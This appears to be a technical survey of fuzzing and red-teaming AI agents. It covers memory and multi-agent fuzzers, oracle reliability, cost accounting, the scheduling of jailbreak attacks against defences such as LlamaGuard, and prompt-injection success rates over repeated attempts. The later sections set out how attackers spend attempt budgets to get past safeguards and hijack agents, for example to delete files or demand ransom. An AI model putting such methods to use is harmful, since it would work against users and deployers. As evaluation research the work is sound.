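A fuzzer that searches for attacks has a clear target, because the tester has written down the attacker's goal or chosen a sink in the code. Nobody writes such a goal for the mailbox assistant's ordinary mistakes, such as telling a colleague the wrong day for a meeting. The fuzzer can still change an input, run the agent and try again, but its oracle has to determine what the assistant should have done. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that this is harder for agents than for ordinary programs because the same request can have several acceptable answers, and which ones are acceptable may depend on who is asking.

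Some mistakes are still easy to detect because they make a tool call stop with an error. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) searches for faulty tool documentation, which sometimes causes such errors but can also lead to a wrong answer with no error message. To detect a wrong answer, the tester needs something to compare it with. U-Fuzz, the memory fuzzer by Meng and colleagues, uses a reference answer. Another fuzzer, FLARE, has a language model judge whether the agents followed a specification.

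### What U-Fuzz changes

U-Fuzz tests agents with persistent memory. Such an agent stores facts from earlier conversations as records and retrieves the most relevant ones for each new request. Each seed is a question and a copy of the memory after a long series of conversations. The fuzzer changes either the question or the memory, but not both at once, so that a difference in behaviour can be attributed to one change.

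Suppose the mailbox assistant has stored that the budget meeting is on Tuesday and the design meeting on Monday. The original question is "When is the budget meeting?"

| Kind of change | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Query: same meaning | "What day is the budget meeting?" | Tuesday |
| Query: different target | "When is the design meeting?" | Monday |
| Query: nothing stored | "Who chairs the budget meeting?" | not in memory |
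| Memory: update | the budget meeting moves to Thursday | Thursday |
| Memory: deletion | the record of the budget meeting is gone | not in memory |
| Memory: unrelated change | a colleague gets a new phone number | Tuesday |

Before running a mutant, U-Fuzz checks that it contains the intended change. For a query, it extracts the person or thing, the attribute and the time period from the new wording and compares them with the plan. U-Fuzz may use a language model to write the new wording, but not to choose the target, and it doesn't accept a mutant on the model's approval alone. For a memory change, it inspects the stored record or the log of the operation. U-Fuzz never asks the agent whether it remembers the new fact, because that is the behaviour under test.

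The fuzzer then runs the original and the mutant on separate copies of the memory, so nothing one run stores can affect the other.

### How U-Fuzz chooses what to try next

At the start of each round, U-Fuzz lists every possible combination of seed, type of change and target. It tries each one before making extra variants of any. A mutant becomes a seed for the next round if it retrieves a record that no earlier mutant in the round retrieved, or produces a new ranked list of records.

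When there isn't enough budget for all the retained mutants, the fuzzer ranks them by the score

$$s = \frac{c+n+d}{3}\ \text{ for rewordings,} \qquad s = \frac{c+n}{2}\ \text{ for all other changes}$$

Here $c$ is the share of retrieved records that are new in this round, and $n$ is 1 for a new ranked list and 0 otherwise. The third term, $d$, measures how much a rewording changed the ranking. It gives more weight to the top places and ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common.

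If a rewording only swaps the top two records, $d$ is 0.1. If the ranked list is new but contains no new records, the rewording scores 1.1/3, or about 0.37, while any other change with the same $c$ and $n$ scores 0.5. The extra term therefore lowers a rewording's priority unless $d$ is above the average of $c$ and $n$. This is a little odd, because a harmless rewording that changes which record comes first is a good sign that retrieval is unstable.

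### What counts as a failure

U-Fuzz checks each run against its stored reference, which contains the expected answer and the valid and outdated records. The mutant generator has no access to this reference. When a question is reworded, U-Fuzz reports a failure if the agent no longer gives the right answer or loses the supporting records. If nothing in memory supports an answer, any factual answer is a failure.

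An update fails if the new record is missing from the retrieved list or the old one ranks above it. For example, the assistant might retrieve the old Tuesday record ahead of the new Thursday one, read both, and still correctly answer "Thursday". U-Fuzz counts this as a failure of memory use. Meng and colleagues don't report how many of the failures in their main experiment ended in a wrong answer.

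Chance can also produce apparent failures. If the agent answers each wording correctly in 90% of runs, a single run of each will show the original succeeding and the rewording failing 9% of the time. Running some unchanged questions twice would show how often this happens, but the experiment has no such control.

### Results with 8,000 and 4,000 executions

Meng and colleagues tested four memory systems on questions from two benchmarks of long conversations, LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S. The budget was 8,000 valid executions on LoCoMo and 4,000 on LongMemEval-S. They compared U-Fuzz with four simpler searches. One made random changes, another let a language model generate and choose mutants freely, a third had a model rank mutants by how likely they were to fail, and the fourth followed only newly reached memory records. They also ran U-Fuzz with only one kind of change at a time.

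The LoCoMo results are the number of unique failures, given as the mean and standard deviation over three campaigns.

| Search | Mem0 | A-Mem | Graphiti | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.7 ± 1.5 | 21.7 ± 5.1 | 18.7 ± 3.2 | 15.0 ± 4.6 |
| Unguided model | 22.0 ± 2.0 | 29.7 ± 3.8 | 27.3 ± 4.0 | 26.0 ± 3.0 |
| Ranked by a model | 23.3 ± 2.5 | 35.7 ± 2.3 | 23.3 ± 1.5 | 25.3 ± 0.6 |
| Coverage only | 27.7 ± 4.0 | 31.3 ± 2.5 | 30.3 ± 3.5 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
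| U-Fuzz, query changes only | 33.0 ± 2.6 | 57.0 ± 1.0 | 39.7 ± 2.9 | 41.3 ± 2.5 |
| U-Fuzz, memory changes only | 27.0 ± 2.0 | 48.3 ± 2.1 | 51.3 ± 2.1 | 27.3 ± 0.6 |
| Full U-Fuzz | 45.3 ± 1.2 | 73.3 ± 3.1 | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 53.7 ± 1.2 |

On LongMemEval-S, the full version again came first on every memory system.

| Search | Mem0 | A-Mem | Graphiti | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simpler search | 26.0 ± 4.4 | 39.3 ± 1.2 | 32.0 ± 3.0 | 29.0 ± 2.6 |
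| Full U-Fuzz | 40.3 ± 2.5 | 66.3 ± 0.6 | 53.0 ± 1.0 | 42.7 ± 1.2 |

U-Fuzz found about 1.5 to 2 times as many failures as the best simpler search in each column. The smallest lead was 13.7 failures, so differences between campaigns are unlikely to explain the gap. Failures were still rare. On LoCoMo, the full version of U-Fuzz needed 109 to 177 executions per unique failure.

Coverage alone was a poor guide to finding failures. On LoCoMo with Mem0, the coverage-only search retrieved 59% of the stored records at least once, close to U-Fuzz's 62%, but it found only 27.7 failures compared with U-Fuzz's 45.3. An agent that has retrieved a record once may still use it incorrectly when the question or the rest of the memory changes.

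The counts are harder to interpret in absolute terms. Meng and colleagues don't define when two failures count as one, or whether an execution means one run or a pair of runs. They also don't name the language model the agents used in this experiment, and they give no token counts or prices.

### Why the two kinds of change peak at different times

On LoCoMo, Meng and colleagues also plotted the number of failures against the number of executions. Query changes exposed failures quickly, but the count levelled off as the fuzzer ran out of new ways to vary the questions. Memory changes exposed failures slowly at first but later exposed some that query changes couldn't.

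The final counts fit this pattern. On LoCoMo with Mem0, separate campaigns of 8,000 executions each found 33.0 failures with query changes and 27.0 with memory changes. The full fuzzer found 45.3, about three quarters of their combined total, with half their combined executions. Across all eight combinations of memory system and benchmark, this share ranged from 67% to 78%. If the rate of finding failures had not slowed for either kind of change, splitting the budget evenly between them would have given about 50%.

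Meng and colleagues attribute the slow start to the work of building and checking a new memory state for each mutant. But the budget counts only valid executions, so that work better explains slow progress per hour than per execution. Query changes would probably compare more favourably under a budget measured in hours than they do in these curves.

The best choice also depends on the memory system. Graphiti stores facts as a network, so updating or deleting one record can change how the agent finds others. It was the only system on which memory changes found more failures than query changes, on both benchmarks. A tester with a small budget could start with query changes on the other three systems, but doing the same on Graphiti would miss many failures.

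### When the tester can see only the reply

Many commercial agents don't show which records they retrieved. In a separate experiment, Meng and colleagues hid this information and gave U-Fuzz only the final reply. The fuzzer then kept a mutant if the agent's reply to it differed enough in meaning from earlier replies.

The U-Fuzz experiments covered Mem0 and Graphiti, each with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 2,000 executions per campaign. In all four combinations, U-Fuzz found more failures than random changes or an unguided model. The experiments didn't include a version at the same budget in which the tester could see the retrieved records, so they don't measure how many failures were missed because the records were hidden. Without the records, the tester also can't always tell which step failed. If the assistant replies "Tuesday", it may have retrieved the old record or retrieved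 the new one and misread it.

### Mistakes in the answer key

U-Fuzz takes its references from the two benchmarks, and some of the benchmarks' answers are wrong. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) found errors in the answers to 99 of 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. Penfield Labs has its own memory product, but *LazyMem* (2026) reports a similar rate from a separate human check, with 19 wrong answers among 314 questions. *DolphinBench* (2026) reports arithmetic errors and mislabelled evidence in LongMemEval.

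The harm from a wrong reference answer depends on what the fuzzer changes. If the key is wrong for a question that the fuzzer only rewords, the agent should disagree with the key both before and after the change, and comparing the two runs can expose the error. A question about a new target has its own reference answer, so an error there can make a correct answer count as a failure. An update is safer because the fuzzer chooses the new value. After a deletion, the fuzzer may have overlooked a second record of the same fact, in which case the agent would be right to keep answering.

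Comparing a reply with the reference answer can also go wrong. Penfield Labs found that the model that grades LoCoMo accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. A grader this lenient would miss many failures in a fuzzing campaign. Meng and colleagues don't describe how they match a reply with the expected answer, and they don't report checking the failures by hand.

### How FLARE gets a specification from source code

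Most applications have no set of correct answers to test against, so *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the expected behaviour from the source code. It tests systems in which several agents divide up a task.

One of their examples makes short videos. A script writer passes text to a voice actor and a graphic designer, and a director combines the results and ends the process. In the tested version, the director got stuck in a loop. The configuration didn't let any agent speak twice in a row, so the director couldn't announce the end after producing the video.

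FLARE first has a language model read the agents' prompts, descriptions and settings, and the rules of the framework the application runs on. The model then writes a specification that covers the order in which agents depend on each other, the conditions for stopping, each agent's task, and the correct use of tools. For the video application, the specification requires the director to make the video only after the sound and images are ready, and then to stop.

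A second prompt produces the *behavioural space*, a list of everything a thorough test should observe. One part lists what each agent may do, plus three kinds of abnormal behaviour: saying nothing for three turns, continuing pointlessly after the task is over, and drifting from the assigned job. The other part lists every order in which the agents may act. The video application has one path if the order is fixed and two if the agents may choose who acts next, because the voice actor and the graphic designer can swap places.

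### FLARE's search and its coverage figures

A FLARE seed contains a task, the settings of the agents' models and a starting order for the agents. The fuzzer can change a model's temperature (how random its output is), replace the model with one from another family, or shuffle the starting order where the application allows it. The task stays fixed during mutation because a different task could make the specification wrong. (The introduction to *FLARE* lists the user's input among the things that the fuzzer changes, which contradicts the description of the method.)

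After each run, a language model matches the log to the behavioural space. Coverage is the share of listed behaviours, or of listed paths, that have appeared so far. If either share rises, FLARE becomes more likely to choose the same seed and type of change again.

Hui and colleagues compared FLARE with three other fuzzers on 16 small open-source applications. FLARE covered 96.9% of the permitted paths, against 87.4% for the best alternative. About two thirds of that gap comes from a single chess application, in which FLARE covered every path and the others covered none. FLARE covered 91.4% of behaviour within agents (91.1% in the abstract), against 90.1% for the best alternative. Both reached 100% when the three abnormal behaviours were excluded, so this measure was too easy to distinguish them.

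The coverage figures also depend on the model that computes them. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro inside FLARE, path coverage fell from 96.9% to 90.6%, and coverage within agents fell from 91.4% to 81.6%. Yet reported failures, not counting crashes, rose from 56 to 67. Gemini 3 Pro may have listed more behaviours or matched them more strictly, which would lower coverage even if the agents did the same things.

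Other designs avoid some of this uncertainty. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) measures which agents, handovers between agents, and permitted and forbidden tool connections have appeared in tests. A program should be able to count most of these from a trace without interpreting the agents' text. *Skill Coverage* (2026) uses a model to decide which expected behaviours a trace shows, but first compares the model's labels with human labels on a sample.

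### FLARE's 56 failures

Once the search ends, one language model compares each log with the specification and reports suspected failures. A second model reviews each report, and the two exchange messages until they agree or reach a limit. With GPT-4.1, this produced 56 failures in addition to five crashes.

| Failure | Number |
|---|---|
| An agent did its task wrongly | 25 |
| An agent misused a tool or left it out | 16 |
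| The system stopped too early or too late | 11 |
| Agents acted in the wrong order | 4 |

In one case, an agent that was supposed to analyse property listings in Rome processed data for Milan. The other fuzzers found only two to six crashes each. These low counts are weak evidence that FLARE searches better, because the other fuzzers' oracles detect only crashes. A fair comparison would apply FLARE's two reviewing models to the other fuzzers' logs, which may well contain many of the same failures.

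Hui and colleagues give no false-positive rate. People checked the specifications and found 61 of the 64 parts correct, but this doesn't show that the 56 reports were correct. The paper doesn't mention any manual review of the reports or confirmation from developers. It also doesn't say how many failures occurred with the developer's own settings, so some may appear only after FLARE has swapped a model.

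The second model's review may remove invented violations, but both models receive the same specification and the same shortened log, which keeps only excerpts from the beginning, middle and end of what each agent wrote. If the specification is wrong or the log leaves out an important sentence, both can make the same mistake. Hui and colleagues also don't report token use, monetary cost or the time limit for a campaign.

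### How often a model's verdict is right

In *LogicHunter*, Long, Zhao and Wang (2026) measured how reliable such verdicts are on a related problem. They fuzzed the code of three agent frameworks, not the agents built on them. Two developers labelled 1,000 failed tests and found that only 28 revealed real bugs. The other failures mostly came from faulty tests.

| Oracle | Reports that were genuine bugs | Genuine bugs found |
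|---|---|---|
| One verdict by GPT-5-mini | 12% | 95% |
| One verdict by GPT-5.2 | 29% | 59% |
| Four investigations by GPT-5-mini that had to agree | 91% | 72% |

In the third method, the model could read the source code, look up documentation and run code before deciding. Giving the single-verdict models the documentation hardly changed the share of their reports that were right. When the third method no longer required four investigations to agree, the share of its reports that were right fell from 91% to 67%, but it found 86% of the bugs instead of 71%. Without the tools for investigating, 91% of its reports were still right, but it found only 36% of the bugs. So the agreement requirement mainly prevented false alarms, while the tools mainly helped the model find more bugs.

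These percentages don't carry over to FLARE because they depend on how common genuine failures are. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 4.2% of the harmless cases, and because only 28 cases in 1,000 were genuine, these false reports outnumbered its correct ones. If 30% had been genuine, the same error rates would have made about 86% of its reports correct. The share of FLARE's reports that are correct could be anywhere between these two results.

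Long and colleagues also had evidence from outside the experiment, since developers confirmed 30 of the 40 bugs that they reported.

### Reference answers compared with specifications

The two oracles have different blind spots, as four cases from the mailbox show.

| What happens | Reference answer | Model judging a specification |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives the old date | detects it | detects it only if the log shows both dates and the specification asks for the latest |
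| It gives the right date, then goes on sending messages | misses it | detects it |
| It gives the right date in unusual words | may report a failure if the comparison is too strict | probably accepts it |
| The developer's prompt asks for the wrong date | detects it if the reference reflects what the user wanted | accepts it |

The last case reflects a general weakness of specifications taken from code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites evidence that model-written checks tend to record what a program does instead of what its developers intended. In one study it describes, tests written from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% for tests that were not. FLARE found the loop in the video application because the prompt and the configuration disagreed. If both had contained the same mistake, the specification would probably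 have contained it too.

A reference answer works better when a question has one checkable answer and the tester can trust its source. For long tasks with many acceptable results, a specification covers more of what can go wrong, but people need to review the reports. Testers could also give the judging model an independent reference, though this combination is almost untested, according to the research review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026).

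Either oracle also needs testing. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) plants seven kinds of defect in a benchmark's oracle, one at a time, and keeps an unchanged copy as a control. A tester could similarly insert known failures into some logs and leave others correct. If the oracle raised no alarm on 50 correct logs, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate for logs of that kind would be 5.8%.

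## Experiments that vary the budget, and how cost is counted

The agent under test uses tokens, and so do the models that write mutants and judge runs. Two campaigns of 1,000 runs can therefore cost very different amounts, and a fuzzer that finds more failures per run may find fewer per dollar.

### Two fuzzers, five units

An attempt is often a single run, but it can be many. AgentVigil's 30 mutants on AgentDojo, for instance, took somewhere between 270 and 1,100 runs. Tool calls measure the work inside a run, tokens measure how much text the models read and write, and monetary cost weights those tokens by price. Wall time also depends on how many runs the tester can do in parallel.

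Suppose two fuzzers test the mailbox assistant. Fuzzer A makes small random changes, and 2% of its attempts cause a leak. Fuzzer B uses a model that reads the last trace before writing each mutant, and 5% of its attempts cause a leak. All figures in this example are made up.

| Per attempt | Fuzzer A | Fuzzer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by the assistant | 4 | 8 |
| Tokens used by the assistant, at $3 per million | 10,000 | 20,000 |
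| Tokens used to write the mutant, at $0.20 per million | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Time | 1 minute, ten attempts at once | 3 minutes, one attempt at a time |

B works on one mutant at a time because it uses each mutant's trace to write the next mutant. The average cost per finding is then as follows:

| Per finding | Fuzzer A | Fuzzer B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 50 | 20 | B |
| Tool calls | 200 | 160 | B |
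| Tokens | 550,000 | 1,000,000 | A |
| Money | $1.51 | $1.32 | B |
| Wall time | 5 minutes | 60 minutes | A |

The right unit depends on what limits the search. Attempts are the right unit if a service blocks an attacker after a few tries, and tool calls are better if each one goes to a paid search service. A team with a release deadline cares mostly about wall time. Dollars measure what the tester pays, but prices change, so a report that gives only dollars is hard to use a year later. If the report lists tokens separately for each model, readers can apply current prices.

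A budget can also leave work out. U-Fuzz's, for example, didn't cover mutants that failed its checks.

### Separating the agent's cost from the fuzzer's

The total cost of a campaign with $m$ mutants and $n$ runs is roughly

$$C = F + n\,(c_{\text{agent}} + c_{\text{judge}}) + m\,(c_{\text{mutator}} + c_{\text{scheduler}})$$

The fixed cost $F$ covers everything the tester does before the first run, such as analysing source code, collecting seeds and writing oracles. The other terms are the average costs of running the agent, judging a run, writing a mutant and choosing what to try next. The judging cost $c_{\text{judge}}$ is close to zero if the oracle is a short program that checks an outbox, but it can be as high as the cost of the run if the oracle is a model that reads the whole trace.

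The tester has little control over $c_{\text{agent}}$, because the product has to be run as users will run it. The fuzzer's own share is easier to reduce, for instance by writing mutants with a cheaper model. In the made-up example, writing mutants accounts for 60% of B's tokens but only 9% of its spending. ChainFuzzer's 331,000 tokens per finding are hard to interpret because a single total doesn't separate the fuzzer's share from the agent's.

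One way to reduce the computing power an agent uses is to cut its runs short, but this changes the test. According to AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, standard evaluations cap the computing power agents can use, and raising the cap changes the measured capability. Something similar probably happens in fuzzing. If the tester stops the mailbox assistant after five tool calls, the campaign can fit more runs into its budget, but it can't find a leak that takes seven calls.

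### Dollars or seeds: an analogy from ordinary software

*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of a ranking that changes with the unit used to measure the budget. In that study, agents searched for bugs in ordinary software, mainly V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. The agents themselves weren't being tested, so the results don't measure how often agents fail, but they are a useful analogy for budgeting.

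Each seed was a report of an old bug. The agent worked out the cause, looked for places in the code where the same cause might produce a new bug, and wrote a program to check. Park and Yun compared a single agent that did all of this work against pipelines that divided it into three or four stages. The table gives the results with the model set to high effort, meaning long reasoning.

| Limit | Pipeline | Seeds | Real bugs | Cost | Hours |
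|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About $1,000 | One stage | 82 | 8 | $994 | 72 |
| | Three stages | 62 | 3 | $994 | 85 |
| | Four stages | 39 | 3 | $986 | 85 |
| 100 seeds | One stage | 100 | 8 | $1,189 | 85 |
| | Three stages | 100 | 3 | $1,583 | 127 |
| | Four stages | 100 | 9 | $2,846 | 225 |

When each pipeline had 100 seeds, the four-stage pipeline found the most bugs, one more than the runner-up. It found three bugs and the one-stage pipeline found eight when each had a budget of $1,000 instead.

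The bug counts alone are too small to support either ranking, because Park and Yun ran each combination only once. If the two pipelines were equally productive per dollar, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur about 23% of the time. The difference in cost per seed is much more reliable. The four-stage pipeline cost more than twice as much per seed in both tests, while both pipelines found between 8 and 10 bugs per 100 seeds. A tester with a fixed amount of money and plenty of seeds would do better with the cheaper design, at least at this effort level. At low effort, the four-stage pipeline found four bugs for $1,000 and the one-stage pipeline found two, even though the one-stage pipeline processed 300 seeds.

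Park and Yun also reran the seeds behind the 21 bugs from these first experiments, five more times each. At high effort, the four-stage pipeline found the expected bug again in 32 of 105 tries, and the one-stage pipeline in 25. A bug found in one campaign was often missing from the next, so counts of three or eight could easily have been different.

The study also had a large fixed cost. To choose a diverse set of seeds, the scheduler first needed a model's analysis of all 669 candidates. This analysis cost $1,068, more than a $1,000 campaign. Park and Yun report this cost separately and note that the tester pays it only once and can reuse the analysis. At medium effort, random selection and the scheduler each found two bugs for $1,000. With 100 seeds, also at medium effort, random selection found six and the scheduler found three. The scheduler reduced overlapping investigations, but there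 is no sign yet that it finds more bugs.

### Scheduling a fixed set of attacks

The next two studies test attacks only by the model's reply to a harmful request. Neither involves an agent using tools, so their success rates don't carry over to agents.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (October 2026) compares four ways of ordering a library of 30 known attacks when each harmful request allows only five attempts. A scheduler puts the attacks in order, and the tester tries them one by one, stopping at the first success or after the fifth failure.

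- The simplest scheduler sorts the attacks by how often each succeeded on an earlier set of 50 requests.
- The second shows these past rates to a language model, together with a description of each attack and of the model under test, and asks it for an order that suits the current request.
- Thompson sampling starts from the past rates and updates them with the results of earlier requests in the same campaign.
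- The last scheduler combines the language model's order with such updates.

Thompson sampling models each attack's success rate as a Beta distribution. An attack with past success rate $p$ starts with $\alpha = 5p+1$ and $\beta = 5(1-p)+1$. For each request, the scheduler draws one random value from every attack's distribution and sorts the attacks by these values. Each success then adds 1 to that attack's $\alpha$, and each failure adds 1 to its $\beta$. Because the values are random, a weaker attack sometimes goes first. An attack with a past rate of 40% initially ranks ahead of one with 80% about one time in eight. Trying weaker attacks first uses up some attempts, but it lets the scheduler detect when an old ranking no longer holds.

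The following results are for GPT-5.2 without added defences. Success is the percentage of harmful requests for which at least one attack worked. Attempts and tokens are averages per request.

| Scheduler | Success, 1 attempt | Success, 5 attempts | Attempts | Attack tokens | Scheduler tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past rates | 36.0 | 77.0 | 2.60 | 3,535 | 0 |
| Language model | 39.0 | 79.0 | 2.50 | 3,357 | 11,885 |
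| Thompson sampling | 43.2 | 77.6 | 2.53 | 2,426 | 0 |
| Language model with feedback | 44.0 | 79.8 | 2.40 | 2,446 | 11,885 |

The average number of attempts includes failures, each counted as five attempts. With the order based on past rates, successful searches took 1.9 attempts on average, but 23% of searches used all five and failed, which raises the overall average to 2.60. With LlamaGuard added, a separate model that screens for harmful content, the average was 2.6 attempts for successes and 4.55 for all requests, so an average over successes alone would hide most of the defence's effect.

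Counting attempts and counting tokens can rank methods differently, because some attacks use much longer texts than others. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Thompson sampling needed slightly more attempts than the order based on past rates (1.22 vs. 1.14) but far fewer attack tokens (813 vs. 1,366).

The researchers list the scheduler's tokens in a separate column, and including them changes the ranking. Dividing attack tokens by the success rate on GPT-5.2 gives about 3,100 tokens per broken request for both schedulers that use feedback, and 4,600 for the order based on past rates. With the scheduler's own tokens included, the language model with feedback needs about 18,000. Roughly 90% of the text that this scheduler reads is the same for every request, and providers can keep such text in a cache and charge less for it. If a cached token cost a tenth of a normal one, the figure would fall to about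 5,900, which is still the highest of the three. (This sum treats all tokens as equally expensive, although they come from different models.)

A scheduler that uses many tokens is easier to justify when the attacks themselves use many. With LlamaGuard in place, most attempts failed, and trying attacks in order of their past success rates took about 70,000 tokens per broken request. Letting a language model with feedback choose the attacks took about 65,000, including the model's own tokens. Thompson sampling took the fewest, about 45,000.

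### What feedback added to past results

Feedback helped most when the past results were out of date. The table shows success rates (%) within five attempts on GPT-5.2. The Backtranslation defence tries to reconstruct what the user really wants, and SmoothLLM checks whether the answer stays the same when the request changes slightly.

| Scheduler | No defence | Backtranslation | SmoothLLM | LlamaGuard |
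|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past rates | 77.0 | 62.0 | 51.0 | 19.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 77.6 | 62.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| Language model | 79.0 | 67.0 | 54.0 | 28.0 |
| Language model with feedback | 79.8 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 34.6 |

Feedback improved either scheduler's results by less than one percentage point without a defence, but by more than six with LlamaGuard. Under LlamaGuard, the attack with the best past record dropped out of the top ten and the seventh-ranked attack rose to first, so a fixed order wasted many attempts.

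Some of this gain may be luck, because schedulers that learn during a campaign depend on the order in which requests arrive. The researchers repeated their tests with five different orders, and the result for Thompson sampling under LlamaGuard varied by 7 points, about as much as the average gain. The result for the language model with feedback varied by only 1 point under LlamaGuard, which makes its gain more convincing.

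The effect was often larger on the first attempt. Against Backtranslation, Thompson sampling raised first-attempt success from 12.0% to 25.4% but hardly changed the rate after five attempts, so feedback there found the same broken requests sooner. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, however, where the past rates were already a good guide, random exploration lowered first-attempt success from 92.0% to 86.2%.

The researchers then removed the past rates. On GPT-5.2 without a defence, a random order broke 19% of the requests within five attempts and Thompson sampling broke 64%. Feedback therefore added 45 percentage points for a tester with no history, compared with 0.6 points for one with good records. Similarly, AgentVigil's search added little to a strong starting corpus on AgentDojo.

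Measuring the past rates also took attempts. Trying all 30 attacks once on 50 requests takes 1,500 attempts, whereas the test itself took about 260 (2.60 for each of 100 requests). *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* doesn't count these earlier attempts in any scheduler's total. This is reasonable for a team that tests many models with the same library, but a team that tests one model once is better off using feedback from the start, without past rates.

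### Where extra attempts stop paying

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) measured how success grows with the number of attempts on each request. The fuzzer had up to 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a judge model scored every reply from 0 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful). The table gives the percentage of requests for which at least one reply reached the given score.

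| Model | Score | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss:120B | 4 or more | 40 | 74 | 90 |
| | 5 | 28 | 46 | 72 |
| gpt-oss:20B | 4 or more | 76 | 96 | 100 |
| | 5 | 48 | 78 | 90 |
| llama3.1:70B | 4 or more | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| | 5 | 36 | 68 | 90 |
| qwen3-8B | 4 or more | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | 5 | 62 | 88 | 94 |

At the lower threshold, returns diminish quickly. On gpt-oss:120B, the most resistant of the four models, the first ten attempts on each request broke 20 of the 50 requests, an average of no more than 25 attempts per request broken. The last 50 attempts on each request broke eight more. The fuzzer stopped working on a request only when it reached a score of 5. Based on how many requests were still open, those eight took an average of roughly 90 to 170 attempts each. On qwen3-8B, attempts after the tenth broke no more requests at this threshold.

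In the hardest case in Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' table, a score of 5 on gpt-oss:120B, success rose by 18 points between 10 and 50 attempts and by 26 points between 50 and 100. That is 4.5 points per ten attempts followed by 5.2, so the curve hadn't begun to flatten by 100 attempts. A tester who stopped at 50 would have missed more than a third of the requests that succeeded within 100. This case is an exception to the paper's conclusion that large budgets are often inefficient because most gains come early.

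The success curve can flatten even while the fuzzer is still finding useful mutations, because the easy requests break first. A rough check is to extend the power law for independent attempts from the early part of the curve and compare it with the later results. For a score of 4 or more on gpt-oss:120B, the results at 10 and 50 attempts predict about 82% at 100, and the fuzzer reached 90%. The difference is only four requests, but it is in the direction expected if feedback improved the later attempts.

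### Repeated attempts on agents

Tests of real agents with several attempts per goal are less common. An early one comes from the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In January 2025, its *Technical Blog* reported experiments on AgentDojo with an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacker's five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom.

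The average success rate across the five goals was 57% with one attempt per attack and 80% with 25. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, nearly all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, so some attacks must have had a very low chance of success. CAISI also found that rates differed widely between goals, and that one of the most harmful goals, running a malicious program, was among the easier ones to achieve.

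In another experiment, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the user tasks in the Workspace environment and tested them on the rest. The best older attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the best new one in 81%. The two experiments used different tasks, but new attacks gained 70 points while repetition gained 23, which suggests that a tester who only replays old attacks is using the budget badly. Counting attempts, however, leaves out the cost of paying people to write new attacks.

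Anthropic publishes attack success rates at several attempt counts in its system cards, the safety reports that developers release with new models. According to VentureBeat's account of the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

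The same model therefore looks safe, fairly safe or unsafe depending on the setting and the number of attempts. The safeguards clearly helped, but an attacker with 200 attempts against the protected agent did about three times as well as an attacker with one attempt against the unprotected agent.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The card for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes a prompt injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan that allows up to 15 attempts. Schneier (2026) quotes the results for several developers' models in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds the figure for Opus 4.8.

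| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so 15 attempts multiplied the success rate by more than six. If all cases had been equally hard, the rate after 15 attempts would have been about 38%. The 3.1% alone could easily make Sol seem about as robust as Opus 5, but Opus 5's 2.0% is the rate after 15 attempts.

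The figures come from Anthropic's own report, and the company has an interest in the comparison, though not in the design of the benchmark. They are also weak evidence about attackers who can make hundreds of attempts. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of independent scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would still be 2.3%. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those for Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it included.

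Other developers have been slower to report repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared documents published up to May 2026. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gave results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and for 1 and 200 attempts in coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, Meta gave no results by number of attempts, and Google published no injection test for its models. OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.6 contains more, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than direct ones.

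Public competitions have much larger budgets. In a contest hosted by Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. They succeeded at least once against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. At least one success is unsurprising with an average of about 19,000 attempts per model, and it can't distinguish a robust model from a weak one, but the number of successes differed sharply between models.

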